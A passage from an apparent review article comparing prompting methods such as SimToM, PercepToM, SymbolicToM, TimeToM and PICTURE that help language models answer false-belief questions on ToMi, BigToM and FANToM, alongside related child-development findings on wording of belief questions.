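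Wellman, Baron-Cohen and colleagues based their method on autistic children's success with photographs, but a thought bubble works more like a sign. When the object has changed, the experimenter tells the child that Sally's bubble is "wrong", although an old photograph would not be wrong in the same situation. The lessons may therefore have taught the children something about false representations that also applies to the note on Mina's table. The tests covered only beliefs and knowledge, so they do not show whether the children would have done better on signs or photographs.

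## Having the model filter the story

An experimenter can hide the shelf from a child only by telling a different story. A language model can write that story itself, and Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this ability to build the SimToM method in *Think Twice*. They took the idea from simulation theory, which holds that people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the other person's position and then answering from there. SimToM gives each step its own prompt.

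### Two prompts

The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events the character knows about. Suppose Mina and Tom enter the kitchen, Mina puts her keys in the drawer and leaves, and Tom then moves the keys to the shelf. The model should return every event except the last. The second prompt contains only what the model returned, tells the model that it is Mina, and asks where Mina will look for her keys. Nobody moves the keys in this shorter story, so the model just has to report where they are. The shelf is still one of the two possible answers, but nothing in the story now connects it with the keys.

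The prompts that Wilf and colleagues used give the model more help than this. For one set of stories, they include three rules: characters know about everything they do, they know about everything that happens in the room they are in, and they know nothing of what happens there after they leave. For another set, the prompt tells GPT models to check whether the character notices the unexpected event in the last sentence. If so, the model should return the story unchanged; otherwise, it should keep only what came before the event. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, object that these instructions are tailored to the structure of the test stories.

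### ToMi and BigToM

The first set of stories comes from ToMi, a benchmark that Le, Boureau and Nickel published in 2019. A program generates the stories from templates, using six kinds of sentence, such as "Oliver entered the front yard" and "The hat is in the basket". Some questions are about where a character will look for an object, and second-order questions are about where one character thinks another will look. There are also memory and reality questions.

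The templates can produce ambiguous stories. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object out of a basket. When the object was a hat and Oliver moved it to a box, 80% of people gave ToMi's answer, that Ethan still thought it was in the basket. When it was an apple and Oliver moved it to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because a pantry is likely to be in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple. Sclar and colleagues therefore added sentences stating which room each container is in. Wilf and colleagues also used a version with such sentences.

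BigToM has more natural stories. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 fill in 200 templates, each with a character's goal, an initial belief and an event that makes the belief false. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. Each template yields 25 variations, for 5,000 items in all. Wilf and colleagues used 800 of them, asking what the character believes or will do.

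### Results in 2023

These are the percentages of correct answers that Wilf and colleagues report for two OpenAI models. Guessing between the two options would give 50%.

| Model and prompt | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | BigToM, false belief | BigToM, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct question | 25.5 | 90.75 | 89 | 96 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 74.25 | 61.75 | 93.25 | 97.75 |
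| GPT-4, SimToM | 87.75 | 81.75 | 92 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5, direct question | 67.25 | 54.25 | 41 | 91.75 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 34 | 77.5 | 56.25 | 95.5 |
| GPT-3.5, SimToM | 81 | 51 | 70.5 | 92.75 |

GPT-4's gain on ToMi is the most striking, but the model started from an unusually low score. When Wilf and colleagues asked it directly where a character would look, it got only 2% of first-order false-belief questions right, which is almost pure reality bias. With SimToM it got 95% right. When Sclar and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same type of question directly, also on ToMi, it got 73% right. Something about the wording or format must have made the error worse in the SimToM experiment, so the gain of 13.5 points over chain-of-thought is probably a better guide to what filtering adds.

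GPT-3.5's gain on ToMi was limited to false beliefs, where its score rose from 67% to 81%. Its score on true beliefs stayed close to chance, so its average over the two rose only from about 61% to 66%, while GPT-4's rose from 58% to 85%. Chain-of-thought had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5, raising its score on true beliefs and halving its score on false ones. To some extent, the prompts seem to have shifted GPT-3.5's bias between the first location and the last.

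On BigToM, GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed because it was already right 89% of the time. GPT-4 had also written the stories, which may have made them easier for it. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by having Claude 2 write a set. GPT-4 did about as well on those, and better than Claude 2 did, so having written the original stories probably explains little of its high score.

Wilf and colleagues also tested two small Llama 2 models. Both gained more than 20 percentage points on BigToM's false-belief questions, but the smaller one dropped from 60% to 44% on its true-belief questions. On ToMi's false-belief questions, the smaller model improved from 28% to 40% and the larger one fell from 39% to 36%.

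### Where the difficulty lies

To find out which part of SimToM mattered, Wilf and colleagues tried several variations with GPT-3.5. The percentages of correct answers to false-belief questions were:

| Version | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.25 | 41 |
| Two-step reasoning without filtering | 31.75 | 37.25 |
| Filtering and answering in one prompt | 58.75 | 50.75 |
| SimToM | 81 | 70.5 |
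| SimToM with three worked examples of filtering | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Human-written filters | 96 | 96 |

When a single prompt asked for both steps, the model wrote out what the character knew and then answered with the full story still in the prompt. This removed about two-thirds of the gain on BigToM and all of it on ToMi. With two prompts but no filtering, the model reasoned step by step and then answered from that reasoning, and it did worse than when it was asked the question directly.

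Four paid annotators also filtered the stories, following the same instructions as the model. They did not see the question and returned only sentences from the original story. Given these filtered stories, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of false-belief questions correctly, so most of its remaining errors with SimToM must have come from bad filtering. Wilf and colleagues conclude that current models could nearly solve these benchmarks if they were better at working out what a character knows.

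But the human annotators had already worked out what Mina knew. Once they have correctly deleted Tom's move, "Where will Mina look?" has the same answer as "Where are the keys?" The 96% score shows that GPT-3.5 can find an object in a short story. Similarly, Steele and colleagues' small model did well when the text mentioned only one colour.

Some of SimToM's advantage over chain-of-thought on ToMi may also come from the three ToMi rules rather than the filtering. To test this, Wilf and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules without any filtering. They report that the rules made no difference, which is roughly true for the direct question, where the false-belief score rose from 67% to 72%. With chain-of-thought, however, the false-belief score rose from 34% to 79%, nearly matching SimToM, and the true-belief score fell from 78% to 48%.

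### One filter for each question

Deleting Tom's move helps the model answer the question about Mina because it removes the keys' current location from the story. If the experimenter next asks where the keys are now, the shortened story gives the wrong answer, because in it the keys never leave the drawer. The model has to go back to the full story to answer that question, and it has to select different events for each character.

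Second-order questions, such as where Tom thinks Mina will look, are harder for SimToM. It keeps only what the first character named in the question knows, in this case Tom. Tom knows everything that happened, so the filter removes nothing and the model has the same problem as before. With SimToM, GPT-4 answered 80.5% of second-order false-belief questions correctly, compared with 95% of first-order ones.

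The overall scores on ToMi rose less than the false-belief scores, partly because only 400 of the 1,000 questions concerned false beliefs. Another 400 concerned true beliefs, and 200 concerned memory or reality. GPT-4's gain of 62.25 points on false beliefs added 24.9 points to its overall score, while its loss of 9 points on true beliefs subtracted 3.6. Its memory and reality scores stayed at 100%, so its overall score rose by 21.3 points, from 66.5% to 87.8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost 14 points on false beliefs and, by the same calculation, about 4 overall. The perfect scores on memory and reality suggest that the models still had the full story for those questions, which are not about any character's view.

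Neither benchmark includes a photograph or a note, so the results do not show whether filtering would help with those. The first prompt would need rewriting, because a note cannot know about events. It could instead ask which events had happened when somebody wrote the note, which the model could answer from the order of events without working out what anyone saw.

### Keeping too much and deleting too much

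A model can make two kinds of mistake when it filters a story, and *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives an example of each from GPT-3.5. In one, based on a BigToM story, a baker called Amaury takes a jar of raisins from the pantry, and his assistant accidentally replaces it with a jar of sultanas. The story ends by stating that Amaury does not notice. The model kept the swap but deleted that last sentence, which was the only clue that Amaury was mistaken. It then answered that he believed the jar contained sultanas.

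In a ToMi story, Liam is in the front yard, where a radish is in a crate. He leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The model kept only Liam's arrival and departure. The filtered story didn't mention the radish, so the model had to choose between "crate" and "bottle" without any evidence, and it chose the bottle.

Jeon and Lee checked GPT-3.5's filtering on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. On 18% of them, the model treated an event the character had missed as one the character knew about, and on 30% it made the opposite mistake. Some of these mistakes must be harmless, since the model gets about 81% of such questions right with SimToM. For example, it does not matter if the model leaves out that Liam saw somebody else enter the yard.

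Deleting too much of the story may also explain why GPT-4 did worse on true beliefs. If Mina watches Tom move the keys, the filter should keep the whole story. A model that deletes the move anyway will wrongly answer "the drawer".

Jeon and Lee blame such mistakes on the strict format, which requires the model to return selected sentences instead of explaining freely what the character knows. Their method, PICTURE, keeps the full story and has the model state what the character does not know.

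Filtering is also limited to stories that contain more than the character knows. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, a 2025 paper on another prompting method, points out that filtering applies only when something in the world changes. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday texts, where the reader often has to supply a missing motive. One question concerned a blogger whose romantic interest had not replied to a message. When asked for that person's perspective, GPT-3.5 suggested that they might have been busy with schoolwork. This was the right answer, though the text only hinted at it. In other cases, the model made up a perspective with no basis in the text.

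### Leaving the deletion to a program

Jung and colleagues propose PercepToM, in which the model labels each sentence with the names of the characters who perceived the event, and a simple program then keeps the sentences labelled with Mina's name. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 78% to 100% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 28% to 94%, but lowered Llama 3 70B's from 80% to 74%. Jung and colleagues also used FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people leave and rejoin, and counted a success only if the model correctly answered five kinds of question about the same piece of information. On false beliefs, PercepToM raised GPT-4o's score from 2% to 57%, while chain-of-thought raised it to 24%. PercepToM is easier to apply to new material than SimToM because the only story-specific rules it needs are about what characters can see or hear.

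The separation also lets researchers test the two parts independently. Jung and colleagues gave the models correct labels for every sentence but left the whole story in place. GPT-4 Turbo answered 72% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly and Llama 3 70B only 32%, both worse than with no labels. When the program used the same labels to delete what the character had missed, the models scored 99% and 98%. Jung and colleagues conclude that models can generally tell who saw what but have trouble ignoring what the character missed, though the labels' cumbersome data format may also have confused some models.

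This appears to conflict with Wilf and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem is working out what the character knows. The difference is probably due to the models used. GPT-3.5, which Wilf and colleagues used for their variations, correctly labelled only 59% of sentences in ToMi's false-belief stories and 23% in its true-belief stories. GPT-4 Turbo correctly labelled more than 93% in both. Better filters help a weak model because it makes mistakes about who saw what. A stronger model identifies who saw what correctly but still answers with the true state when the full story is in its context.

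SymbolicToM, by Sclar and colleagues, keeps a separate record of the story for each character. Each record is a graph, in which the keys, the drawer and the room are points and relations such as "is in" are links between them. Another graph records the true state. As the program reads each sentence, it uses language models to extract the new state and detect which links have become false, then updates the graphs of the characters who were present. It also keeps graphs of what Tom thinks Mina believes, for second-order questions. To answer the question about Mina, it retrieves the sentences behind the links in her graph and gives them to a model with the simpler question "Where are the keys?" This raised GPT-4's scores from 73% to 94% on first-order false beliefs and from 64% to 89% on second-order ones. For reality questions, the program can use the graph of the true state, and GPT-4 answered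 94% of these correctly, down from 100%. But the method depends on stories told in chronological order, and rewording ToMi's sentences caused more errors in the graphs.

SymbolicToM also worked well on new plots. Sclar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, after which it answered 98.5% of ToMi questions correctly. Its scores fell to 51%, 68% and 32% on three sets of stories with the same kinds of sentence but different structures, so it had evidently learned the usual order of events in ToMi more than a way of tracking beliefs. GPT-4 scored 100% on all three sets with SymbolicToM, and 58%, 62% and 97% without it.

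The two methods differ most clearly on true beliefs. Even with correct labels and automatic deletion, GPT-4o answered only 66% of ToMi's true-belief questions correctly, but with SymbolicToM it got them all right. Jung and colleagues suspect that the simpler question is responsible. It may also help that SymbolicToM discards outdated links. If Mina watches the keys go from the drawer to the shelf, PercepToM keeps both locations, because she saw both. SymbolicToM keeps only the shelf, so the model cannot mistakenly name the drawer. The same mistake may explain why GPT-3.5 scored only 82% on all ToMi questions with human-written filters. If its memory and reality scores stayed at 100%, it must have got only about 59% of the true-belief questions right.

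### Later models

Later tests of SimToM have given inconsistent results. Jung and colleagues found that it cut GPT-4o's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 90% to 45%, while Jeon and Lee measured 88% with the same method, model and question type. *UniToMBench* (2025) reports fairly consistent gains for OpenAI's models but losses on some tasks for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B, particularly in stories that develop over several stages. With SimToM, these models sometimes answered as if all the characters knew the same things.

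*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compared several prompts on three open-weight models and four benchmarks. SimToM was the best prompt in only one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, where it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 40.5% to 45.6%. A version of SymbolicToM was best in two, with gains of about six points. However, many of the benchmark questions concern attitudes, deeply nested beliefs or changes in mental states over time, so the small gains are weak evidence of how well the prompts would work on simple stories like Mina's.

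## Marking when things happened

Marking the time keeps Tom's move in the story, where filtering would delete it, and makes it clearer which moment matters. Psychologists usually add a phrase to the question specifying when the character will search, while computer scientists have labeled the events in the story.

### Time words in the question

The usual question is "Where will Maxi look for his chocolate?" Some experimenters ask instead, "When Maxi comes back, where will he look first?" In the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, this wording was the only feature of the task whose effect depended reliably on age. It helped older children but not younger ones. The meta-analysis gives no odds ratio for this interaction, but the test statistic (F = 7.57 with 1 and 358 degrees of freedom, p = 0.006) implies a small effect, explaining about 2% of the variation that the separate effects of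 age and wording leave unexplained. Age alone explained 39% of the total variation.

Wellman and colleagues suggest that the question's added length and complexity may cancel out the benefit for younger children. The direction of the effect is evidence against the processing-load account, and the interaction shows that their analysis could detect when an effect depended on age.

The meta-analysis includes 18 conditions from Lewis and Osborne (1990), who worried that the typical question was unclear about time. A child might take it to mean "Where will Maxi end up looking, after he fails to find his chocolate?", which makes "where it is now" a sensible answer. Bloom and German list this study among those that made the question more specific. But a time phrase does not make the task easy. In *Growing out of your own mind*, Sobel (2023) reports on 1,231 children, just over four years old on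 average, who saw that a crayon box contained candles. When asked what they had thought was in it "before I showed you", 52% were right. When asked what somebody else would think, without such a phrase, 55% were right.

Siegal and Beattie (1991) had a similar worry, that three-year-olds hear "Where will Sally look?" as "Where should Sally look?" They told children where a character's pet really was and where the character thought it was, then asked either where the character would look or where the character would "look first". Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006), in *Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures*, repeated the experiment with 194 children in Iran. Each child heard two stories, so guessing would produce two correct answers 25% of the time. The percentages of children who were right both times were:

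| Study and age | "Look" | "Look first" |
|---|---|---|
| Siegal and Beattie, three | 20 | 60 |
| Siegal and Beattie, four | 30 | 65 |
| Yazdi and colleagues, three | 9 | 38 |
| Yazdi and colleagues, four | 43 | 75 |

Three- and four-year-olds gained similar amounts, with increases of 40 and 35 percentage points in Siegal and Beattie's study and 29 and 32 in Iran, where the benefit did not differ reliably with age. Even among the Iranian children under three and a half, "look first" raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 40%. Yazdi and colleagues think the meta-analysis found a different pattern because it stopped collecting studies in January 1998 and so missed several later ones with three-year-olds. Their experiment also assigned children to the two questions at random, whereas the meta-analysis mostly compared different studies. Their result is therefore better evidence about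 "look first", though the meta-analysis covered other time phrases too. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts interpret the evidence more cautiously, as showing a benefit for some age groups but not all.

The Iranian three-year-olds who heard "look first" seem to have included some children who could answer the clearer question and others who still could not. As a group, they gave correct answers about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. But if all 45 had guessed, about 22 would have been right on exactly one of the two stories. Only 12 were, while 17 were right on both and 16 on neither.

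The word "first" might also suggest to children that the pet's real location is the wrong answer. Both research groups checked this with true-belief controls. Across their combined small samples, "look first" raised correct answers about false beliefs from 7 of 25 children to 17 of 21, while correct answers about true beliefs fell from 24 of 25 to 17 of 21. The word may have misled a few children, but if children had generally named the other place, they would have made many more errors on the true-belief stories.

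### What the wording clarifies

If the wording only clarifies what the experimenter is asking, children who benefit from it already understood belief, and the gain is weak evidence about reality bias as a difficulty with beliefs. But misunderstanding cannot be the whole problem, because children also fail when asked "Where does Sally think her marble is?" That question does not mention searching, so a child cannot mistake it for one about where Sally should search. Yazdi and colleagues put it to 22 British children with an average age of three years and three months, all of whom had passed a true-belief version. Only three answered correctly. Ten others failed it but passed when asked where Sally would look first, and no child showed the reverse pattern.

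Surian and Leslie (1999) offer another explanation, that "first" draws attention to the place where Sally left the marble, so that the child needs less effort to suppress the true location. This would explain why "look first" also helps four-year-olds who know what Sally thinks but often fail to predict where she will go if she wants to avoid the object. These older children had apparently understood the ordinary question. But nothing moves in Siegal and Beattie's stories, so the word could not remind children of an earlier location, and clarification seems the better explanation there.

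Neither kind of help works for everyone. According to a post on the philosophy site Minds Online, Surian and Leslie found that a similar change did not improve autistic participants' answers.

### Numbering the events

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMETOM*, put the time marks in the story. Their method, TimeToM, is a series of prompts that needs no extra training. In the first, the model labels each sentence:

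- t1: Mina and Tom enter the kitchen.
- t2: Mina puts her keys in the drawer.
- t3: Mina leaves the kitchen.
- t4: Tom moves the keys to the shelf.

The labels give the order of events, not clock times. Next, the model lists the labelled events that each character is aware of, following rules about rooms much like those in SimToM. Mina's list runs from t1 to t3 and Tom's from t1 to t4. Hou and colleagues call such a list a temporal belief state chain. To answer a question about Mina's own belief, the model deletes arrivals and departures from her chain, which leaves only t2, and then answers as Mina from that event.

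For a question about what Tom thinks Mina believes, the model keeps the arrivals and departures because they show which events each character missed. A tool called the belief solver finds the times that appear in both characters' chains, which here are t1, t2 and t3. It then replaces "Where does Tom think Mina will look?" with "Where will Mina look?", using only the events at those times, and the answer is the drawer. The model is given this answer alongside its own first attempt and answers again. SimToM, which filters only by Tom's perspective, has no such step.

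The shortcut assumes that people who witness the same event know that the others witnessed it too. Suppose Mina secretly watches through the window as Tom moves the keys. Now t4 is in both chains, so the solver's answer is the shelf. But Tom does not know that she was watching, so he still expects her to look in the drawer.

### Separating the timestamps from the chain

Hou and colleagues used the same ToMi questions as the SimToM experiments. The percentages of correct answers, first with SimToM and then with TimeToM, were:

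| Model | False belief | True belief | Beliefs about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40 → 47.25 | 46.5 → 67 | 39.25 → 57.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.5 → 44.75 | 72 → 73.5 | 53.75 → 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 → 82 | 51 → 70 | 57.25 → 71.5 |
| GPT-4 | 87.75 → 98.75 | 81.75 → 90.75 | 75.75 → 94.5 |

The gains on true beliefs make sense if the labels help. When Mina watches Tom move the keys, her chain contains both the drawer and the shelf, and the model has to choose the later location. On BigToM, GPT-4 was already right 97.5% of the time, so it had almost no room to improve. On FANToM, TimeToM raised GPT-4's score on belief questions from 76% to 93%. GPT-4 also answered all five kinds of question correctly in 42% of cases, up from 9%.

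These scores are for the whole method. To test the timestamps alone, Hou and colleagues gave the two Llama models the labelled story and asked the question directly. They report no such scores for the GPT models, but they do report how much the chain added on questions about a single character's belief. Subtracting that gain from the final score gives the two figures marked "about" in this table of percentages correct:

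| Model | Direct question | With timestamps | With timestamps and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39 | 52.75 | 56.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.75 | 58.5 | 61.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.75 | about 70 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4 | 50.75 | about 66 | 95.5 |

Most of the gain came from the timestamps for the Llama models and from the chain for the GPT models, presumably because the GPT models were better at working out what each character had witnessed.

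Timestamps did not reliably reduce reality bias, though. They raised the smaller Llama model's score from 51% to 73% on true beliefs and from 64.5% to 88% on memory and reality questions, but only from 28% to 30% on false beliefs. Evidently they helped this model to follow the story but not to set the true state aside. The larger model's score on false beliefs rose from 39% to 52% with timestamps but fell back to 45% with the full method, where the model's chains may have contained errors that did more harm than leaving the whole story in place.

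A test of the chain without timestamps would complete the comparison, and SimToM is close to such a test. On questions about a single character's belief, GPT-4 scored 93.75% with SimToM and 95.5% with TimeToM. So once GPT-4 has filtered the story, the timestamps and the deletion of arrivals and departures add very little. The improvement is larger on questions about beliefs about beliefs, and much of it comes from the solver. GPT-4 was right 79% of the time before using the solver, 96% when it answered directly from the solver's shared events, and 95% when it weighed that answer against its first attempt. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 65%, 69% and 72%.

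### Tests on later models

The solver needs two accurate chains. If a model gets each chain right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, both will be right only 81% of the time. Hou and colleagues expected better models to solve this problem, but a 2025 survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, still describes most models as struggling to build the chains accurately.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *EnigmaToM*, tested TimeToM on seven models available in late 2024. They had to rebuild it from the published prompts because the original code was not available. Besides ToMi and FANToM, they used HiToM, which has longer stories and asks about as many as four levels of belief. These are the percentages of correct answers, first with a plain question and then with TimeToM:

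| Model | ToMi | HiToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72 → 57 | 38 → 32 | 40 → 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 → 63 | 33 → 46 | 43 → 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 → 68 | 47 → 30 | 49 → 30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 → 59 | 53 → 30 | 55 → 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 → 74 | 53 → 62 | 49 → 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 → 87 | 46 → 42 | 53 → 41 |
| GPT-4o | 77 → 72 | 52 → 63 | 48 → 40 |

TimeToM helped in only five of the 21 comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying what a character perceived in longer or more complicated stories. That fits the losses on FANToM's long conversations, but not those on ToMi, whose stories average about ten sentences. The rebuilt prompts or the required answer format may explain some of the difference from the 2024 results, and Xu and colleagues were testing TimeToM against their own method. Even so, TimeToM is not a dependable remedy, because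 it lowered GPT-4o's score on ToMi. It did give Qwen 2.5 72B the best ToMi score of any method they tried with that model, so it can work well when a model handles its steps correctly.

### One timeline for Mina and the photograph

Clock times make it easier to compare Mina with the photograph. Suppose the story runs as follows:

- 9:00: Mina puts her keys in the drawer and leaves it open.
- 9:01: A camera on a tripod photographs the drawer.
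- 9:05: Mina takes a last look at the keys and leaves.
- 10:00: Tom moves the keys to the shelf.

The keys are in the drawer from 9:00 until 10:00 and on the shelf after that. A model can work out where the keys are in the photograph by looking up their location at 9:01, where Mina believes they are by looking up 9:05, and where they really are by looking up the present. If someone wrote the note at 9:02, the model can look up that time, and it could use the date on a retrieved document in the same way. The method also gives the right answer, the shelf, in the control stories, where the camera takes its picture at 10:01 or Mina stays until 10:05 and watches the move.

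A list of witnessed events is harder to adapt to photographs. TimeToM asks which events a character is aware of and includes the rule that anyone in a room is aware of everything that happens there. The camera is still on its tripod when Tom moves the keys at 10:00, so under this rule its list would include the move, and the model would wrongly answer that the photograph shows the keys on the shelf. Someone would have to rewrite the instruction to ask what had happened by the time the camera took the picture, but the timestamps could stay the same.

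This is an argument about the method, not an experimental result. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues asked about photographs or notes, so their experiments don't show whether timestamps would reduce reality bias in questions about them. Knowing the relevant moment may also not be enough. The children tested by Perner's group often made mistakes about Peter's T-shirt even when the question named the moment when Mary looked or the camera clicked.

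The photograph is also the easier case, because its time never changes. For Mina, the model must work out when she last learned something about the keys, which may not be when she was last in the kitchen. If she comes back at 11:00 but doesn't see the drawer or the shelf, her belief still dates from 9:05. If Tom phones at 11:30 to tell her about the shelf, her belief changes even though she has seen nothing. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) describes a test for such changes, in which a model has to report a character's earlier belief, the character's current belief, and the turn of the conversation at which it changed.

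Timestamps also work only for representations that were once correct. If Tom lies to Mina that the keys are in the car, she will look there, but the keys were never in the car, so no point on the timeline matches her belief. The same is true of a note that was wrong when Tom wrote it.

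## Reasoning aloud and stating what a character does not know

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves Mina's story unchanged and has the model reason aloud before answering. A model that has written "Mina left before Tom moved the keys" should then answer "the drawer". The method helped some early models and made others worse. A later method, PICTURE, has proved more dependable by also prompting the model to say what Mina does not know.

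### Why plain chain-of-thought had mixed effects

In experiments by Wilf and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting nearly tripled GPT-4's score on ToMi's false-belief questions but halved GPT-3.5's. It also lowered the scores of the two small Llama 2 models, from 28% to 24% and from 39% to 16.5%. Each model's true-belief score moved in the opposite direction. Only GPT-4's average over the two kinds of question rose by more than two points, from 58% to 68%. In the other three models, writing out the reasoning mostly changed how often they chose each of the two locations.

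In an example from Wilf and colleagues, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk without her noticing, and she adds cinnamon. Asked which latte she thinks the customer received, models using chain-of-thought often wrongly answer "oat milk and cinnamon". A model that goes through the story in order reaches the oat milk after the whole milk. Its reasoning therefore ends on the true state unless it states that the woman missed the swap, which an instruction to think step by step doesn't require.

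On BigToM, reasoning aloud seems to have helped GPT-3.5 predict a character's action from the character's belief, but not work out the belief itself. Chain-of-thought raised its score from 12.5% to 41% on questions about what a mistaken character will do, but only from 69.5% to 71.5% on questions about what the character believes. More reasoning of the same kind did not help on ToMi either. GPT-3.5 got 33.5% of false-belief questions right when it produced several chains of reasoning and gave the most common answer, and 26% with tree-of-thoughts, which compares alternative lines of reasoning.

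### Two scores for the same test

Wilf and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought answered 34.0% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly. Jeon and Lee, who developed PICTURE, used the same questions and prompt but report 55.3%, and they do not explain the gap. Both papers report 77.5% for true beliefs and 97.5% for memory and reality, and their overall scores are close, at 64.1% and 65.2%.

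Jeon and Lee's figures do not fit together if 400 of the 1,000 questions concern false beliefs, 400 true beliefs and 200 memory or reality, as they do in the experiments by Wilf and colleagues. The overall score would then be:

0.4 × 55.3 + 0.4 × 77.5 + 0.2 × 97.5 = 72.6

An overall score of 65.2% requires a false-belief score of about 37%, which is close to the 34% in the earlier paper. GPT-3.5 therefore probably performed much the same in both experiments, and the gap probably comes from how Jeon and Lee tabulated the results. The reported scores are also inconsistent for several other methods. For example, PICTURE's scores with GPT-3.5 imply 82% overall, but the paper gives 77.5%. Jeon and Lee may therefore have grouped the questions differently, rather than made a simple misprint. The overall scores are the safer comparison on ToMi.

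### Stating what the character missed

In a preliminary test, Jeon and Lee spared the model from having to work out who saw what. They took ToMi stories in which Jung and colleagues had labelled who perceived each event, and put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event Liam had missed. The models did substantially better on false beliefs and no worse on true beliefs. Jung and colleagues had also given their models the whole story with correct labels, but the models did worse than with no labels. Those labels listed the characters who perceived each event, so the model had to infer from the absence of Liam's name that he did not know, whereas Jeon and Lee's phrase states this directly.

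PICTURE, which Jeon and Lee published in August 2026, has the model write such statements itself. The first prompt contains the whole story, the question and, for ToMi, the same three rules about rooms that SimToM uses. It also includes an instruction to think step by step about which events the character does and does not know about. For Mina, the model might write that she knows she put the keys in the drawer but does not know that Tom moved them. A second prompt contains this reasoning and repeats the question.

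The table shows some of the percentages of correct answers. FANToM, the benchmark of conversations that people leave and rejoin, has two columns because the discussion below uses its true-belief scores.

| Model and prompt | BigToM, false belief | ToMi, false belief | FANToM, false belief | FANToM, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct question | 41.1 | 64.6 | 10.8 | 96.1 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 56.1 | 55.3 | 49.1 | 77.2 |
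| GPT-3.5, SimToM | 70.4 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5, PICTURE | 86.0 | 83.5 | 58.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o, direct question | 88.6 | 80.2 | 52.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 90.2 | 83.3 | 76.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o, SimToM | 91.5 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o, PICTURE | 96.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 79.6 |

Jeon and Lee also tested two Llama 2 models. Across the four models and three benchmarks, PICTURE beat the best of the other prompts on false beliefs by an average of 7.3 percentage points, with margins from 1.4 to 15.6. It also did best on all three benchmarks with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

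PICTURE also reduced the mistakes about who knew what that Jeon and Lee had found in SimToM's filtering. On the same 50 ToMi questions, GPT-3.5 treated an event the character had missed as known on 18% with SimToM and 2% with PICTURE. It treated a known event as missed on 30% with SimToM and 6% with PICTURE. The sample is small, but the drop from 24 mistakes to four is large.

The exact wording of the instruction matters little. GPT-3.5 scored between 82.3% and 83.5% on ToMi's false-belief questions with six different phrasings, but only about 57% when a remark about the weather or a nearby restaurant replaced the instruction. Even when told to ignore what the character thinks, the model scored 77%. Mentioning the character's point of view may account for much of the gain.

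PICTURE still fails when the model misstates what the character knows, as it did in 80% of the 50 wrong answers that Jeon and Lee examined. In one story, Emma is in the lounge when Alexander moves some peas to a bathtub, and she leaves afterwards. The model wrote that she had left before the move, so it treated her true belief as false. Other errors came from questions about what one character thinks another believes, because the prompt covers only one character's knowledge.

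### Conversations and the cost of filtering

In one FANToM conversation, Richard leaves to receive a delivery. While he is away, Elena tells Kobe that her biggest challenge as a parent is protecting her son while letting him learn things for himself. After Richard returns, the question is what he believes Elena's challenge was. One option describes the challenge, and the other, which is correct, is that he is unaware of it. The benchmark counts this as a false-belief question, although Richard is ignorant of the challenge rather than mistaken about it. A model prompted to state what Richard does not know has therefore nearly answered the question already.

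When asked directly, GPT-3.5 chose the option containing the information almost every time, whether or not the character had heard it. PICTURE corrected much of this bias but made all four models less accurate on true beliefs than direct questions did. Plain chain-of-thought reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on true beliefs by the same amount, so PICTURE's nine-point advantage over it on false beliefs is a clear improvement. With PICTURE, GPT-4o scored about 15 points higher on false beliefs than with chain-of-thought, but about six points lower on true ones.

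Jeon and Lee then added filtering back. GPT-3.5 had to explain what the character did and did not know, delete everything the character had missed, and answer from what remained. Its false-belief score fell from 58.1% to 34.6% on FANToM, but only by about five points on BigToM and two on ToMi. They attribute this to mistakes in the deletion.

Scores on FANToM may also have fallen most because, once the model has deleted Elena's remarks, the text no longer shows that Richard missed anything, but one of the answer options still describes her challenge in full. The extra step also made the model answer without its earlier reasoning. When GPT-3.5 filtered the conversation with SimToM and then reasoned step by step about what was left, it scored 52.8%, so filtering probably explains only a small part of the fall. Agentic-ToM, a filtering method in which the model can use tools to analyse each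 character's perspective, scored 64.5% with GPT-3.5, better than PICTURE.

### The Stroop comparison

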